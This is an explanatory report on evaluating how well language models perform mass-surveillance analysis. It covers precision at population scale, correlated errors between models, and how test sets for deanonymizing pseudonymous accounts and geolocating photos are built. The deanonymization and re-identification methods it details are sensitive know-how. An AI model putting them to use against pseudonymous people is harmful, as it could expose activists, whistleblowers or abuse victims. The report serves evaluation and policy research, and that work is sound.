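# Assessing AI Capability for Automated Mass Surveillance Analysis

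## What surveillance analysis is and what it means to test it

Surveillance analysis turns collected data about people into identifications, locations, profiles or alerts that an official can act on. Collection is the earlier step of gathering the data, which may mean tapping a cable, putting up a camera or buying records from a broker. Until recently, people did most of the analysis by reading, listening and looking. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do part of it. Experiments are needed to determine how well they do it, how cheaply, and on how many people at once.

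### Collection and analysis

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights described the stages by which a state intercepts and analyses communications in bulk. An intelligence service first intercepts and stores the traffic. It then searches the store using selectors, such as email addresses, or more complex queries, and software does most of this work. An analyst examines the results. Finally, the service keeps and uses the product, and may share it. The court held that the right to private life applies at every stage, but that the intrusion grows as the process advances. It did not consider intercepting messages and immediately discarding some of them to be a particularly significant interference.

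In that scheme, no human looks at anything until the third stage, where work has always piled up. By the first half of 2004, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had collected 85 billion phone and online records, but it was badly short of linguists who could make sense of captured communications, as Lee and Williams (2016) reported in *Drowning in Information*. Documents that The Intercept (2015) published show the same complaint seven years later. A deputy director put the agency's holdings at two petabytes at any given time, equivalent to 20 million filing cabinets, and asked how many cabinets that made per analyst.

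A slideshow from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, illustrates the problem with numbers. If an analyst gets three leads and one is interesting, the analyst may have time to follow it up, but a list of three hundred leads with ten interesting ones is "probably not much use." Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, which is one in three for the short list and one in thirty for the long one. Recall is the share of the true targets that the system finds. If both lists came from the same traffic, the long one has ten times the recall, but the analyst still prefers the short one because checking leads takes time. A machine that could check all three hundred for a few pence would reverse that preference. Cheaper analysis therefore speeds up existing work and also makes usable a great deal of collected material that nobody could afford to look at before.

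The shortage of analysts has protected most people, though no parliament ever voted for that protection. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of London, where cameras are everywhere but nobody is watching what they record. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's reporting of Edward Snowden's NSA leaks, recalls that when Congress pressed the agency for results, it could point only to a single $8,500 donation to a Somali militant group.

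In a document that The Intercept published, an NSA columnist observed that more computing power had in the past increased the staff's workload instead of reducing it. Keyword search and automatic filtering had been around for years by then. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) explains that a language model can now combine information from thousands of documents and interpret slang and allusion, while earlier tools could read each communication only in isolation. Whether that is enough to end the shortage has to be tested.

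### An invented case

Suppose a government wants the names of the people who organised a protest march in its capital, but has no suspects. It has a month of intercepted messages, public posts about the march, several thousand photographs and phone location records.

Surveillance analysis begins with sorting. A keyword search for "march" returns every spectator who used the word and misses the careful organiser who wrote only about "Saturday". A language model can find that organiser because it matches on meaning. Just Security gives a similar example, in which an official asks a model who is organising a protest and it can identify someone who never used the word, without anyone typing that person's name. This matters legally in the United States because, under one major programme, the restrictions on retrieving Americans' communications apply when an analyst enters an identifier.

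Suppose the sorting leaves a dozen accounts that seem to give instructions. Several are pseudonymous, meaning they have a persistent name that isn't openly tied to a real person. Deanonymization is linking such an account to its owner or to another of the owner's accounts. The clue may be a fact the writer mentioned in passing, such as an employer, a street or an illness, or it may be the writing style. Identifying who wrote a text from its style is called authorship attribution. Either way, the analyst needs a candidate pool, which is the set of people to search for a match. Finding a match among forty members of a students' union is much easier than finding one among every adult in the country.

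One of the accounts has posted a picture of banners drying in a courtyard. Geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where someone took it. Here the clues might be the brickwork, a drainpipe and part of the skyline. Geolocation gives the courtyard's address, and the phone records show who was there that evening.

The government can now join these fragments of information into profiles of each person's job, relatives, beliefs and contacts. It can then track these people with software that checks each day's new data and raises an alert when two of them meet or one buys a train ticket to the capital.

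Errors in one step of this chain carry into the next. If each of the five steps were right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 59% of the time. A real chain could do better, because a profile that makes no sense exposes a bad match, or worse, because plausible details soon accumulate around a wrong name. Scores for the separate steps are therefore not enough to determine how well the whole chain would work.

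Ball describes a similar scenario in an American city and asserts that existing language models would be more than capable of running it. He had spent months talking to police, former intelligence agents and people inside AI companies. His assertion is still a claim about what the models can do, and a tester can check it step by step.

### What a model can do, what it agrees to do and what harm follows

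People who argue about AI and surveillance often conflate these issues, but evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers set the model up to do its best and score the results against ground truth, the known correct answer. They can do this for most of the invented case, because a particular person wrote each post and the photographer stood in a particular place. They can't score predictions about who will turn dangerous in the same way. Just Security points out that if a model flags a man as a future attacker and he never attacks, nobody can say whether the model was wrong or something intervened.

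*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) studies refusal, which is when a model declines a request. It examines whether current models will help build or explain surveillance systems when a user asks. Neither a fluent explanation nor a refusal shows whether the model could pick one author out of ten thousand. Refusing more is also not always better, because a model may over-refuse, that is, decline a legitimate request.

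Refusals matter most when the developer controls access to the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually run them on their own servers, where they can watch for abuse and close accounts. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so a commercial chatbot's refusals are at most an inconvenience to a user who has a capable open-weight model.

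The harms from surveillance analysis, such as arrests, lost jobs and people no longer going to meetings, come later and depend on police, courts and the available data as much as on any model. The closest thing to harm that a tester can measure is uplift, which is how much better an actor does with a model than without it. Uplift depends on both the model and the user, so the same score may mean a great deal for one user and little for another.

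### Three kinds of user

A national agency with bulk access holds the contents of communications, including those of people nobody suspects. In 2025 the NSA had close to 350,000 foreign targets under Section 702, an American law that also lets it collect messages from Americans in contact with them. Executive Order 12333 permits collection without a target. Just Security recounts that in one programme under that order, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. A test relevant to such an agency has to include speech and several languages, start without a suspect, and count false alarms very strictly, because almost everyone in the data is innocent. A model's refusal to help may hardly matter to the agency, since it may be able to train its own. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*,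 part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, describes an army intelligence unit training its own language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations.

A local police force holds camera footage, arrest photographs, seized phones and case files. It usually starts from a crime, and often from a suspect, so the candidate pool can be small. Tests should measure whether a system's matches are correct on blurred pictures and short messages, because a match may lead directly to an arrest. However, police work can expand into bulk monitoring. Hong Kong's police have installed about 5,000 cameras, which they credit with helping to solve nearly 2,200 cases. They plan 60,000 by 2028, and in November 2026 they switched on facial recognition across the system, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*.

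Private contractors tend to hold only a little information about each person, such as number plates, phone locations and purchases, but they hold it on very many people. Flock, an American company, runs a network of number-plate cameras, and *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) argues that its system can track dissenters. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, a campaigning body, describes other firms that merge Americans' personal data into large government databases. The relevant test for this kind of work is whether a model can tell that a car, a phone and a shop account belong to the same person. Cost per record matters more to a contractor than to a spy agency, because the contractor has to sell the result at a profit.

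These users also work together. In August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies about a platform that would apply generative AI to billions of communications, location, financial and social media records and support at least 500 simultaneous users. Agents would ask questions in ordinary language and receive timelines, maps and relationship graphs. The request was market research and did not commit the agency to anything. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records* notes that ICE describes the platform as a tool for criminal investigation, not mass surveillance.

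### Who decides what counts as "mass"

That denial is hard to assess because "mass domestic surveillance" has no settled definition. The American government says its foreign intelligence programmes do not count because it does not aim them at Americans. Just Security replies that they still collect enormous quantities of Americans' communications. They disagree over whether to judge a programme by whom the state meant to watch or by whose data it ends up holding. The same phrase was at the centre of a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

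Legality does not settle the matter either. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Bulk intercept of electronic communications violates right to privacy* (2021), the Strasbourg judges called bulk interception "a valuable technological capacity" and accepted that states have a legitimate need for secrecy about it. They still found that Britain had broken the convention, in part because its system lacked independent authorisation. On that reasoning, the same analysis might have been lawful with better safeguards. The type of government does not divide the cases neatly. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six deployed systems in countries from the Netherlands to China and found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies.

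The same skills also have beneficial uses. In August 2025, software searched more than 2,600 drone images of an Italian mountainside within hours and flagged a red helmet, which led rescuers to a climber missing for nearly a year. The account comes from a press release in Police1's *AI in Policing*, but it is plausible. Journalists geolocate war footage to check captions, and detectives identify who wrote threatening letters. A capability score doesn't distinguish between these uses and harmful ones, since a model that can locate a courtyard for a reporter can also locate it for the secret police. Purpose and authority matter when deciding what a model should refuse, and they make that decision much harder.

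### How much the agencies disclose

Agencies are already using these tools. In a 2026 speech reported by Professional Security, GCHQ's director said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations". In April, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA's deputy director described an intelligence report that AI had written without human involvement and promised AI "co-workers" on all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

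Details are much scarcer. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year investigating how British intelligence agencies use AI and published its findings in November 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that the agencies' AI can likely analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement and identify targets, and that all this happens "almost entirely in secret". The conclusion is tentative because British freedom-of-information law does not cover the intelligence agencies, so the group reasoned from speeches by their heads, from what police forces do and from reports about other countries. It also relied, by its own account, on assumptions about what AI tools can do. Its findings are therefore good evidence that the agencies use AI on large stores of personal data, but weaker evidence for any particular use. Better capability tests would improve what outsiders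 can infer about the agencies.

Horsley (2026), New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence, has access to secret information about the country's two intelligence agencies. His report, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, says that neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs for them. They used it for jobs such as triaging large or unstructured data for human analysts. This is only partly reassuring, because triage is the first step of the invented case and determines whose messages a human ever reads. Horsley had to leave the technical capabilities out of his public summary, which gives no error rates.

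An outside tester usually doesn't know which model an agency runs or what data it feeds in, but can give publicly available models tasks that resemble the agency's and measure how well they perform. The agency might do better than these results if it has richer data and a specially trained model, or worse if its recordings are messy and its staff are overworked.

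## Choosing measures that hold at population scale

Suppose a tester shows a model the messages of 500 protest organisers and 500 people who are not organisers, and asks it to identify the organisers. The model finds 450 of the organisers and wrongly flags five of the others. Its accuracy, the share of all its answers that are correct, is 94.5%, and its precision is almost 99%. Both figures depend on the tester's decision to make half the sample organisers. In a real country, organisers might be one person in ten thousand, so a program that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate.

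### From error rates to precision

Recall and the false positive rate are the same in the sample and the country, provided the people in both are alike. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the target group whom the system flags (five in 500 here, or 1%). But the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the target group, differs between the two.

Call the base rate π, the recall R, the false positive rate F and the population N. The system flags πRN people correctly and (1 − π)FN people wrongly. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

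Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In a country of 100 million people where the state is looking for one person in 10,000, a recall of 90% means the model finds 9,000 of the 10,000 targets. With a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 999,900 of the other 99,990,000 people. Its precision is therefore about 0.9%, compared with almost 99% on the balanced sample.

To reach 90% precision in this country, a system would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000, and a small benchmark can't establish a rate that low. A system that produces no false positives on 1,000 innocent cases could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 300,000 wrong flags across the country. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would require roughly 300,000 innocent cases with no false positives.

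Surveillance systems also check each person many times. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person. Each fact matches a suspicious pattern by chance for 0.5% of innocent people, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. In a city of a million innocent people, it flags about 226, because any 15 matches are enough, even though a particular set of 15 would almost never occur together. False alerts are also more common where the state watches most closely. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of equal size and finds that the one with four times the chance of a match on each fact gets about 23 times as many false alerts. A single average rate can therefore be very misleading, and a tester should report the rate for each group.

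Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain population such systems inevitably fail. His main result counts a system as unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person, a much stricter standard than any police force uses. He also hasn't checked his model against operational data. The system he models only counts matches, while a language model can use context to dismiss some of them.

### Checking every flag twice

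Suppose a second model with the same error rates re-examines everyone the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it flags 8,100 of the 9,000 targets and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, but recall falls to 81% because both models have to flag each target. A third independent check would raise precision to nearly 99% and lower recall to 73%.

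The assumption that most needs testing is that the models' errors are independent. A journalist who interviews march organisers exchanges messages with them that look a lot like an organiser's. If one model mistakes the journalist for an organiser, a second model that reads the same messages may well do the same.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of answers right, compared with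 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but that answer did not always win the vote. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters.

None of these tasks involves surveillance, and exam questions with one tempting wrong option may exaggerate how often errors coincide. The results are still reason enough not to assume that errors are independent.

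*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a simple way to work out the effect. Each model's tendency to err on a case, Z, has a shared part and a part of its own:

Z = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ

Here U is how misleading the case is to every model, ξ is noise specific to one model, and ρ is the correlation between two models' values of Z. A model errs when its Z passes a cutoff, which the tester sets to give the right overall error rate. If ρ is 0.5 and each model's false positive rate is 1%, the second model repeats about 13% of the first one's false flags, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. About 130,000 innocent people then stay on the list, and precision is about 6% instead of the 45% that independent errors would give. If the two models make exactly the same errors, the second check removes no false flags.

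A tester can directly measure what share of the innocent people flagged by the first check are also flagged by the second. This share will probably be lower if the second check uses different evidence, such as location records instead of messages, than if it is another model reading the same text.

### Two ways to name the wrong person

So far the system has answered yes or no about each person. In deanonymization, it tries to identify *which* person, so it can make two different mistakes. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of forty members of a students' union runs a pseudonymous account. If the owner is one of the forty, the system may name the right member, name the wrong one or abstain (give no name). If the owner isn't a member, any name is wrong.

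Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a version of the precision formula that keeps these mistakes apart:

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

In this version π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the candidate pool. The other terms are:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of accounts *with* a match for which the system names the right person. It is the same thing as recall.
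- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of accounts *with* a match for which it names the wrong person.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of accounts *without* a match for which it names anybody.

Suppose the three rates are 50%, 2% and 1%. If every account has a match, precision is 96%. It falls to 33% if one account in a hundred has a match, and to 0.5% if one in 10,000 does. A test in which every account has a match can't show this fall, because 1 − π is zero, which makes the last term zero. Lermen and colleagues ran most of their experiments that way, but in one they added 5,000 accounts without a match to 5,000 with one. They could then measure the three rates once and calculate precision for any π.

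The method is sound, but it needs a lot of data when matches are rare. By this calculation, the system still identified at least 9% of matchable accounts at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. At that base rate, 90% precision and 9% recall require a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about one in a million. One wrong name among the 5,000 unmatched accounts would have raised the measured FPIR to one in 5,000 and cut precision to about 4%. The result therefore depends on the system having assigned no names to those accounts. That is encouraging for an attacker, but 5,000 accounts are far too few to show a rate of one in a million.

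### Recall at fixed precision

Most matching systems attach a confidence score to each answer. A tester can accept answers starting with the most confident and stop before precision falls below a chosen level, such as 99%. The system abstains on everything below that cutoff. Its recall at 99% precision is the share of matchable accounts it correctly identified above the cutoff.

The choice of precision can greatly change how two systems compare, so a tester who reports recall at only one level may miss most of an improvement. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the forum Hacker News, adding a model that reasoned about the most likely candidates raised recall from 26% to 54% at 90% precision, and from 4% to 45% at 99% precision.

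Plain accuracy counts an abstention as a mistake and so favours systems that guess. Testers should also record abstentions separately from refusals, because an abstention for lack of evidence is a limit on capability, while a refusal might disappear with a different model. Lermen and colleagues combine the two in one experiment on 33 interview transcripts, where they report 22 "refusals or abstentions".

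The cutoff is only useful if it still works on new data, and that depends on calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A system calibrated on a balanced sample, where half the people are targets, will be far too confident about matches in a whole population. In the balanced sample, 90% confidence means that the evidence favours a match by nine to one. If only one person in 10,000 is a target, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09%. The tester should also choose the cutoff on one set of data and score it on another, since otherwise the cutoff will be fitted to quirks of the test data.

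Finally, a recall figure means little without the size of the candidate pool. In the Hacker News experiment, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line on which each tenfold increase in the pool lowers recall by about nine percentage points. The line projects 45% recall at a million candidates and 27% at 100 million, but nobody has measured recall at those sizes. A bigger pool also helps the analyst in one way, because it is more likely to contain the person sought.

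### People per analyst per day

Analysts usually have to check the flags. Throughput is the number of people a system can process per analyst per day, including the time analysts spend on wrong flags. If an analyst can check 20 flags a day, the 1,008,900 flags from the single check take about 50,000 working days. The system therefore screens roughly 2,000 people per analyst per day, because it dismisses nearly everyone without human review. The table compares this with the two-check systems.

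| Checks on 100 million people | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | People screened per analyst per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% | 2,000 |
| Two, independent errors | 8,100 | 9,999 | 45% | 110,000 |
| Two, false positives correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 8,100 | 130,000 | 6% | 14,000 |
| Two, identical errors | 9,000 | 999,900 | 0.9% | 2,000 |

The figure of 20 flags a day is invented, so a tester would have to time real analysts to replace it. The real figure could also change with the model used. Lermen and colleagues' automated agents took minutes over identifications that could take a human investigator hours, so a model may shorten each check as well as reduce the number of checks. The tester should also score the analysts' decisions, because people with too many flags to check may start approving them unread.

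### How much error a repressive state tolerates

Many people have concluded from the base-rate arithmetic that mass surveillance can't work. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006), the security writer Schneier published a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor. Rudmin assumed 300 million Americans, 1,000 of them terrorists, and an NSA system with 40% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%. Only 1.3% of the people flagged would be terrorists, and Rudmin called the system useless for finding them.

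A reader commented under the post that having to look at only a hundred people to find one terrorist "seems rather useful to me". Rudmin's own figures support this, since the system would narrow the search from one terrorist in 300,000 people to about one in 76. Those odds are far too low to justify an arrest, but they are a good start for further checks if the agency has enough staff to make them. Often it did not have enough. Schneier, in *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return*, cites a New York Times report that NSA eavesdropping produced thousands of tips a month, all of them false alarms.

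How much precision is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake. Schneier points out in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that card companies can use data mining to find fraud because a false alarm leads only to a phone call. If the state values catching a target at b and counts the harm of acting against an innocent person as c, then acting on a flag is worthwhile to it when precision exceeds c / (b + c). A court that would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person needs precision above about 91%. A government that would accept two hundred wrongful arrests to catch one organiser needs only about 0.5%, so it could act on the raw flags of the single check and arrest a million people.

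Democracies don't always require automated screening to be highly precise before a human reviews the results. The EU's Court of Justice permits algorithmic screening of air passengers' records and relies on human reviewers to control false positives, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025). In the paper's experiment, people's acceptance of such errors was surprisingly high.

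The best evidence that a state can accept large numbers of wrong flags comes from Xinjiang, in western China, where police use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In about a week of June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 to internment camps and arrested 706, according to leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put 2,096 under surveillance and were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508. That leaves about 400 people, so officials seem to have cleared hardly anyone. The Chinese government calls the documents fabricated.

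Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees and concludes that the authorities held the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The system had very low precision as a way of finding terrorists, but its flag on one woman was correct by its own criteria, because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. The authorities had widened the target from people planning violence to people who pray, travel or phone abroad, which made the base rate high. If the state seeks one person in twenty, the single check from the earlier example has a precision of 83%. The base-rate argument, though strong against a search for rare, hidden people, is therefore weak against the persecution of a large group.

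Some states don't need to punish the right people. An official in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas led his colleagues to detain people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator with poor information about his enemies and shows that he will knowingly punish people who aren't enemies. The paper finds support for this in the archives of Stalin's three major repressions. If the model is right, better analysis might spare some innocent people while making it easier to destroy the real opposition.

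In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that flagging the wrong people harms even autocrats. A low threshold flags innocent people, who come to resent the state and learn that obedience doesn't protect them, while a high one misses real opponents. Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which confined people whose phones showed red, often with no workable appeal. Anger at the controls contributed to nationwide protests in November 2022, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks.

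This shows that a powerful state can misjudge how much coercion people will bear, but it is weaker evidence about statistical error. The protesters objected to lockdowns as a whole, and in Henan, the most notorious case, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red on purpose. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that processing power alone can't change the arithmetic of rare events, but a lower false positive rate can. In their example of ten threats among a million people, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.001% reduces the false alarms from about 10,000 to ten.

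Their argument that human checks on each flag create a labour bottleneck has better support. The official in Xinjiang said he and his colleagues could not have finished their verification tasks if they had taken them all seriously, so they asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. "Everyone wants to leave," he said. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that false positives restrained the system more by exhausting its staff than by troubling its leaders. A language model that did the checking would remove that restraint even if it checked no more carefully than the officials did.

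## Building test sets without exposing real people

To measure any of these rates for deanonymization, a tester has to know who owns each account. The accounts that matter most belong to people who hide their identity, such as activists, whistleblowers and people escaping an abusive partner. A tester who correctly names one of them has done the harm under study. Often the tester can't tell whether the name is right, because the only person who could confirm it wants to stay anonymous.

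To avoid exposing anyone, researchers build test sets from volunteers, invented people, or accounts whose owners are publicly known. Each choice changes who is in the test, which biases the results.

### Hiding a link that the owner published

Lermen and colleagues looked for people whose public Hacker News biography linked to their LinkedIn profile, and used the link as ground truth. A language model deleted the link and other direct identifiers, and the system under test had to match each Hacker News account to its LinkedIn profile without them. The largest set made this way has 987 LinkedIn profiles and 995 Hacker News accounts.

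The researchers had a model remove any detail that would lead straight to the account's owner if someone searched for it online, such as a personal website, social media handle or code repository. The model replaced the name of a project the owner had founded with a general description. It kept universities, hobbies, local cafés and the names of colleagues, since searching for a colleague's name would lead to the colleague rather than the owner.

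Keeping colleagues' names in a test set is debatable, since a colleague's name and a job title may be enough to find a staff page. When preparing partly invented interviews for *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) deleted everyone's name, including collaborators' names. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. Differences in deletion rules change how hard the task is, so testers should publish their rules along with the score.

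The main bias comes from which people are included. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile expects readers to know who they are and has no reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a home town. A person hiding from the police may never have mentioned either, or may have lied about both, and deleting identifiers from the LinkedIn user's text doesn't reproduce the hiding person's habits.

### Splitting one person's posts in two

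Few people link their accounts publicly, so Lermen and colleagues also made pairs by splitting single Reddit accounts in two. One half serves as the unknown account and the other as its match.

One version splits each user's posts by community. The first half holds the user's 2024 posts in the main film forum, and the second holds the same user's posts in five smaller film forums. All 9,781 users mentioned at least one film in both halves, but for 48%, only one film appeared in both.

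The other version splits by time. Lermen and colleagues took users with at least three years of activity and 200 comments, and excluded likely bots. They split each user's comments at the date that left the most comments in the smaller half, then discarded those from the six months before and after it. The one-year gap stops a system from matching the halves through a news story or a house move that both mention. Each half had to keep at least 100 comments. They did this for 5,000 users and added 5,000 unrelated accounts to the candidate pool to make the search harder. These added accounts are separate from the 5,000 accounts with no match, which they used to measure false positives. They built the whole dataset twice, once for tuning the system and once for the final test.

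Splitting one person's comments into two halves gives certain ground truth and doesn't depend on people who advertise their identity. But that person wasn't trying to stop anyone from linking the halves, while a dissident who opens a second account may change topics, spelling and hours of posting. The filters also make the task easier, because they select people with hundreds of comments, who give the system much more data than someone who posts a few times a year.

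A tester can also deliberately make the halves less alike. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, using film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They copied between two and eight of a user's ratings, changed about half of them by one star, moved the dates by up to three weeks and asked an AI agent to find the user among 1,000. Varying the number of copied ratings shows how little information the agent needs to identify someone.

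### Invented people and volunteers

*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthPAI, a dataset that imitates Reddit without using real people's data. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with a writing style and eight attributes: age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. Models given these profiles then wrote 7,823 comments to each other in 103 threads, with instructions to stay in character without stating the attributes outright. GPT-4 tagged what a reader could infer from each comment, a person reviewed the tags, and only tags that matched the profile became ground truth.

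Forty people tried to tell SynthPAI's synthetic comments from real ones and were right 51.9% of the time. They judged 83% of the real comments to be human-written, but also 79% of the synthetic ones. This is only limited evidence of realism, because half the comments are under 70 characters and give a reader little to judge. A more useful check compared the scores of 18 models, which were about 10% less accurate on SynthPAI than on real Reddit data but ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the difference to real people sometimes stating their age, income and location outright in a post. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that SynthPAI's users have fewer and much shorter posts than real ones. The dataset is therefore good for comparing models, but its absolute scores probably understate what a model can learn from a real account.

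A test set of invented people also can't test deanonymization, because they have no staff pages or second accounts to find. Wen and Li compromised by combining real biographies with invented conversations. They chose 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity, gathered facts from web pages these people had linked to, and had a model write an interview with each about using AI at work. The tester knows who each person is, and the web contains real information about them. However, 57% of them are journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, who are easier to find than most people. The method also attributes opinions to real people who never expressed them, and Wen and Li warn against treating the answers as evidence of anyone's views.

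Volunteers would solve the problem of consent more directly. People with a secret second account could disclose it to the tester in confidence, or paid participants could run staged accounts for some months. Either would provide human writing with known answers. But the people with the most to lose are the least likely to volunteer, participants who know about the test may write more carefully, and their posts will mention friends who haven't consented. Establishing a very low false positive rate would also take far more people than a tester could recruit. Volunteers may be most useful as a check on the other methods. A few dozen people who try to hide would show how much link removal overstates recall.

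### Photographs that expose nobody

In geolocation the answer is a place, so testers can choose pictures that don't identify anyone. For *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) built EarthWhere, a set of 810 images. They took 310 of these from videos on YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili in which someone works out where a picture was taken. They accepted only public, non-synthetic material that revealed the location and contained no personally identifying information. They kept one frame from each video and deleted its EXIF data (information stored in the image file, which can include GPS coordinates).

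Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, used 1,080 images from Google Street View. To imitate social media posts without copying real ones, they had a model write Korean captions. Three native speakers judged 63% of a sample of 120 captions to be human-written.

Both choices affect the difficulty. Every picture in a geolocation video can be located, and the video's maker probably picked it for that reason. Street View mostly shows what a camera can see from a public road, so it provides little evidence of how well a model could locate a photo of a courtyard full of drying banners. Screening for personal information may also remove clues an investigator would want, such as a school badge or an envelope on a table.

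### Whether false positives carry over

Lermen and colleagues accept that their test sets may overstate recall, because the people in them are easier to find. They argue that the false positive rate still applies to real targets, since a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about the average internet user than about the people in the test. If they are right, testers can rely on these test sets to measure how often a system identifies the wrong person, which is the error that matters most to innocent people.

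In their own experiments, a web-searching agent named the wrong person for 7% of 338 Hacker News users, 3% of 36 people from a Reddit careers forum (one error) and 20% of 25 academics on Reddit (five errors). With so few errors in the last two groups, chance may explain much of the difference, but the results give little support for a constant error rate.

The interviews in AgentDoxx support the claim better. Across fifteen model configurations, 90% of confident answers about professors were correct, compared with 48% of those about actors. But the models also identified far fewer of the actors, 6% compared with 51%. These figures imply about six confident wrong names per hundred transcripts in both groups, despite the difference in precision.

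The same would happen to the system in the earlier example, which named the right person for 50% of matchable accounts and the wrong one for 2%. If its recall dropped to 5% among people who hide better, and it still named the wrong person for 2%, its precision would fall from 96% to 71%, even if every account had a match. So Lermen and colleagues claim too much when they add that a guess is likely to be correct whatever the setting.

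The rate itself may also not always hold. Suppose an account belongs to a nurse who keeps bees and has no presence on the web, while another beekeeping nurse in the same town has a public profile. An agent that searches the web will find only the second nurse. This can't happen in a link-removal test, because every account's author has a public profile. The 5,000 Reddit accounts with no match come closer to this case, but they belong to the same kind of user as the rest of the test.

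Calibration can also fail when a model's configuration changes. When Wen and Li turned off web search for one model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, the share of its "very high" confidence answers that were correct fell from 99% to 55%. Testers should therefore use accounts that have no match to measure false positives again for each new population and configuration.

### Leftover identifiers and memorised answers

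If the deletion step misses a username, the test measures little more than the ability to use a search engine. Wen and Li had two models separately look for exposed identifiers, and people reviewed every transcript that either model flagged. Ko and colleagues worked with search histories that AOL released in 2006 and used a model to discard any in which users had searched for their own name or pasted in a CV.

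Standard redaction software masks names, dates and similar items, but that isn't enough to prevent identification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) reports that between 26 and 40 of 53 real interview transcripts remained identifiable after such redaction, depending on the model used to attack them. However, some of the remaining details should stay in the test set, such as a job, a project and a period of employment that together fit only one person, because the test should measure whether a model can identify someone from such combinations. One workable rule is to delete any detail that identifies the person in a single ordinary search and keep details that identify them only in combination.

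A test on the live web is also weaker because the page that contains the answer is still online. Wen and Li therefore blocked every search result from the Reddit forum where they had found their subjects. The test data can also appear in the results. When they ran an agent on real interview transcripts that were already public, 60 of its 124 confident results pointed to the published dataset instead of a person or business.

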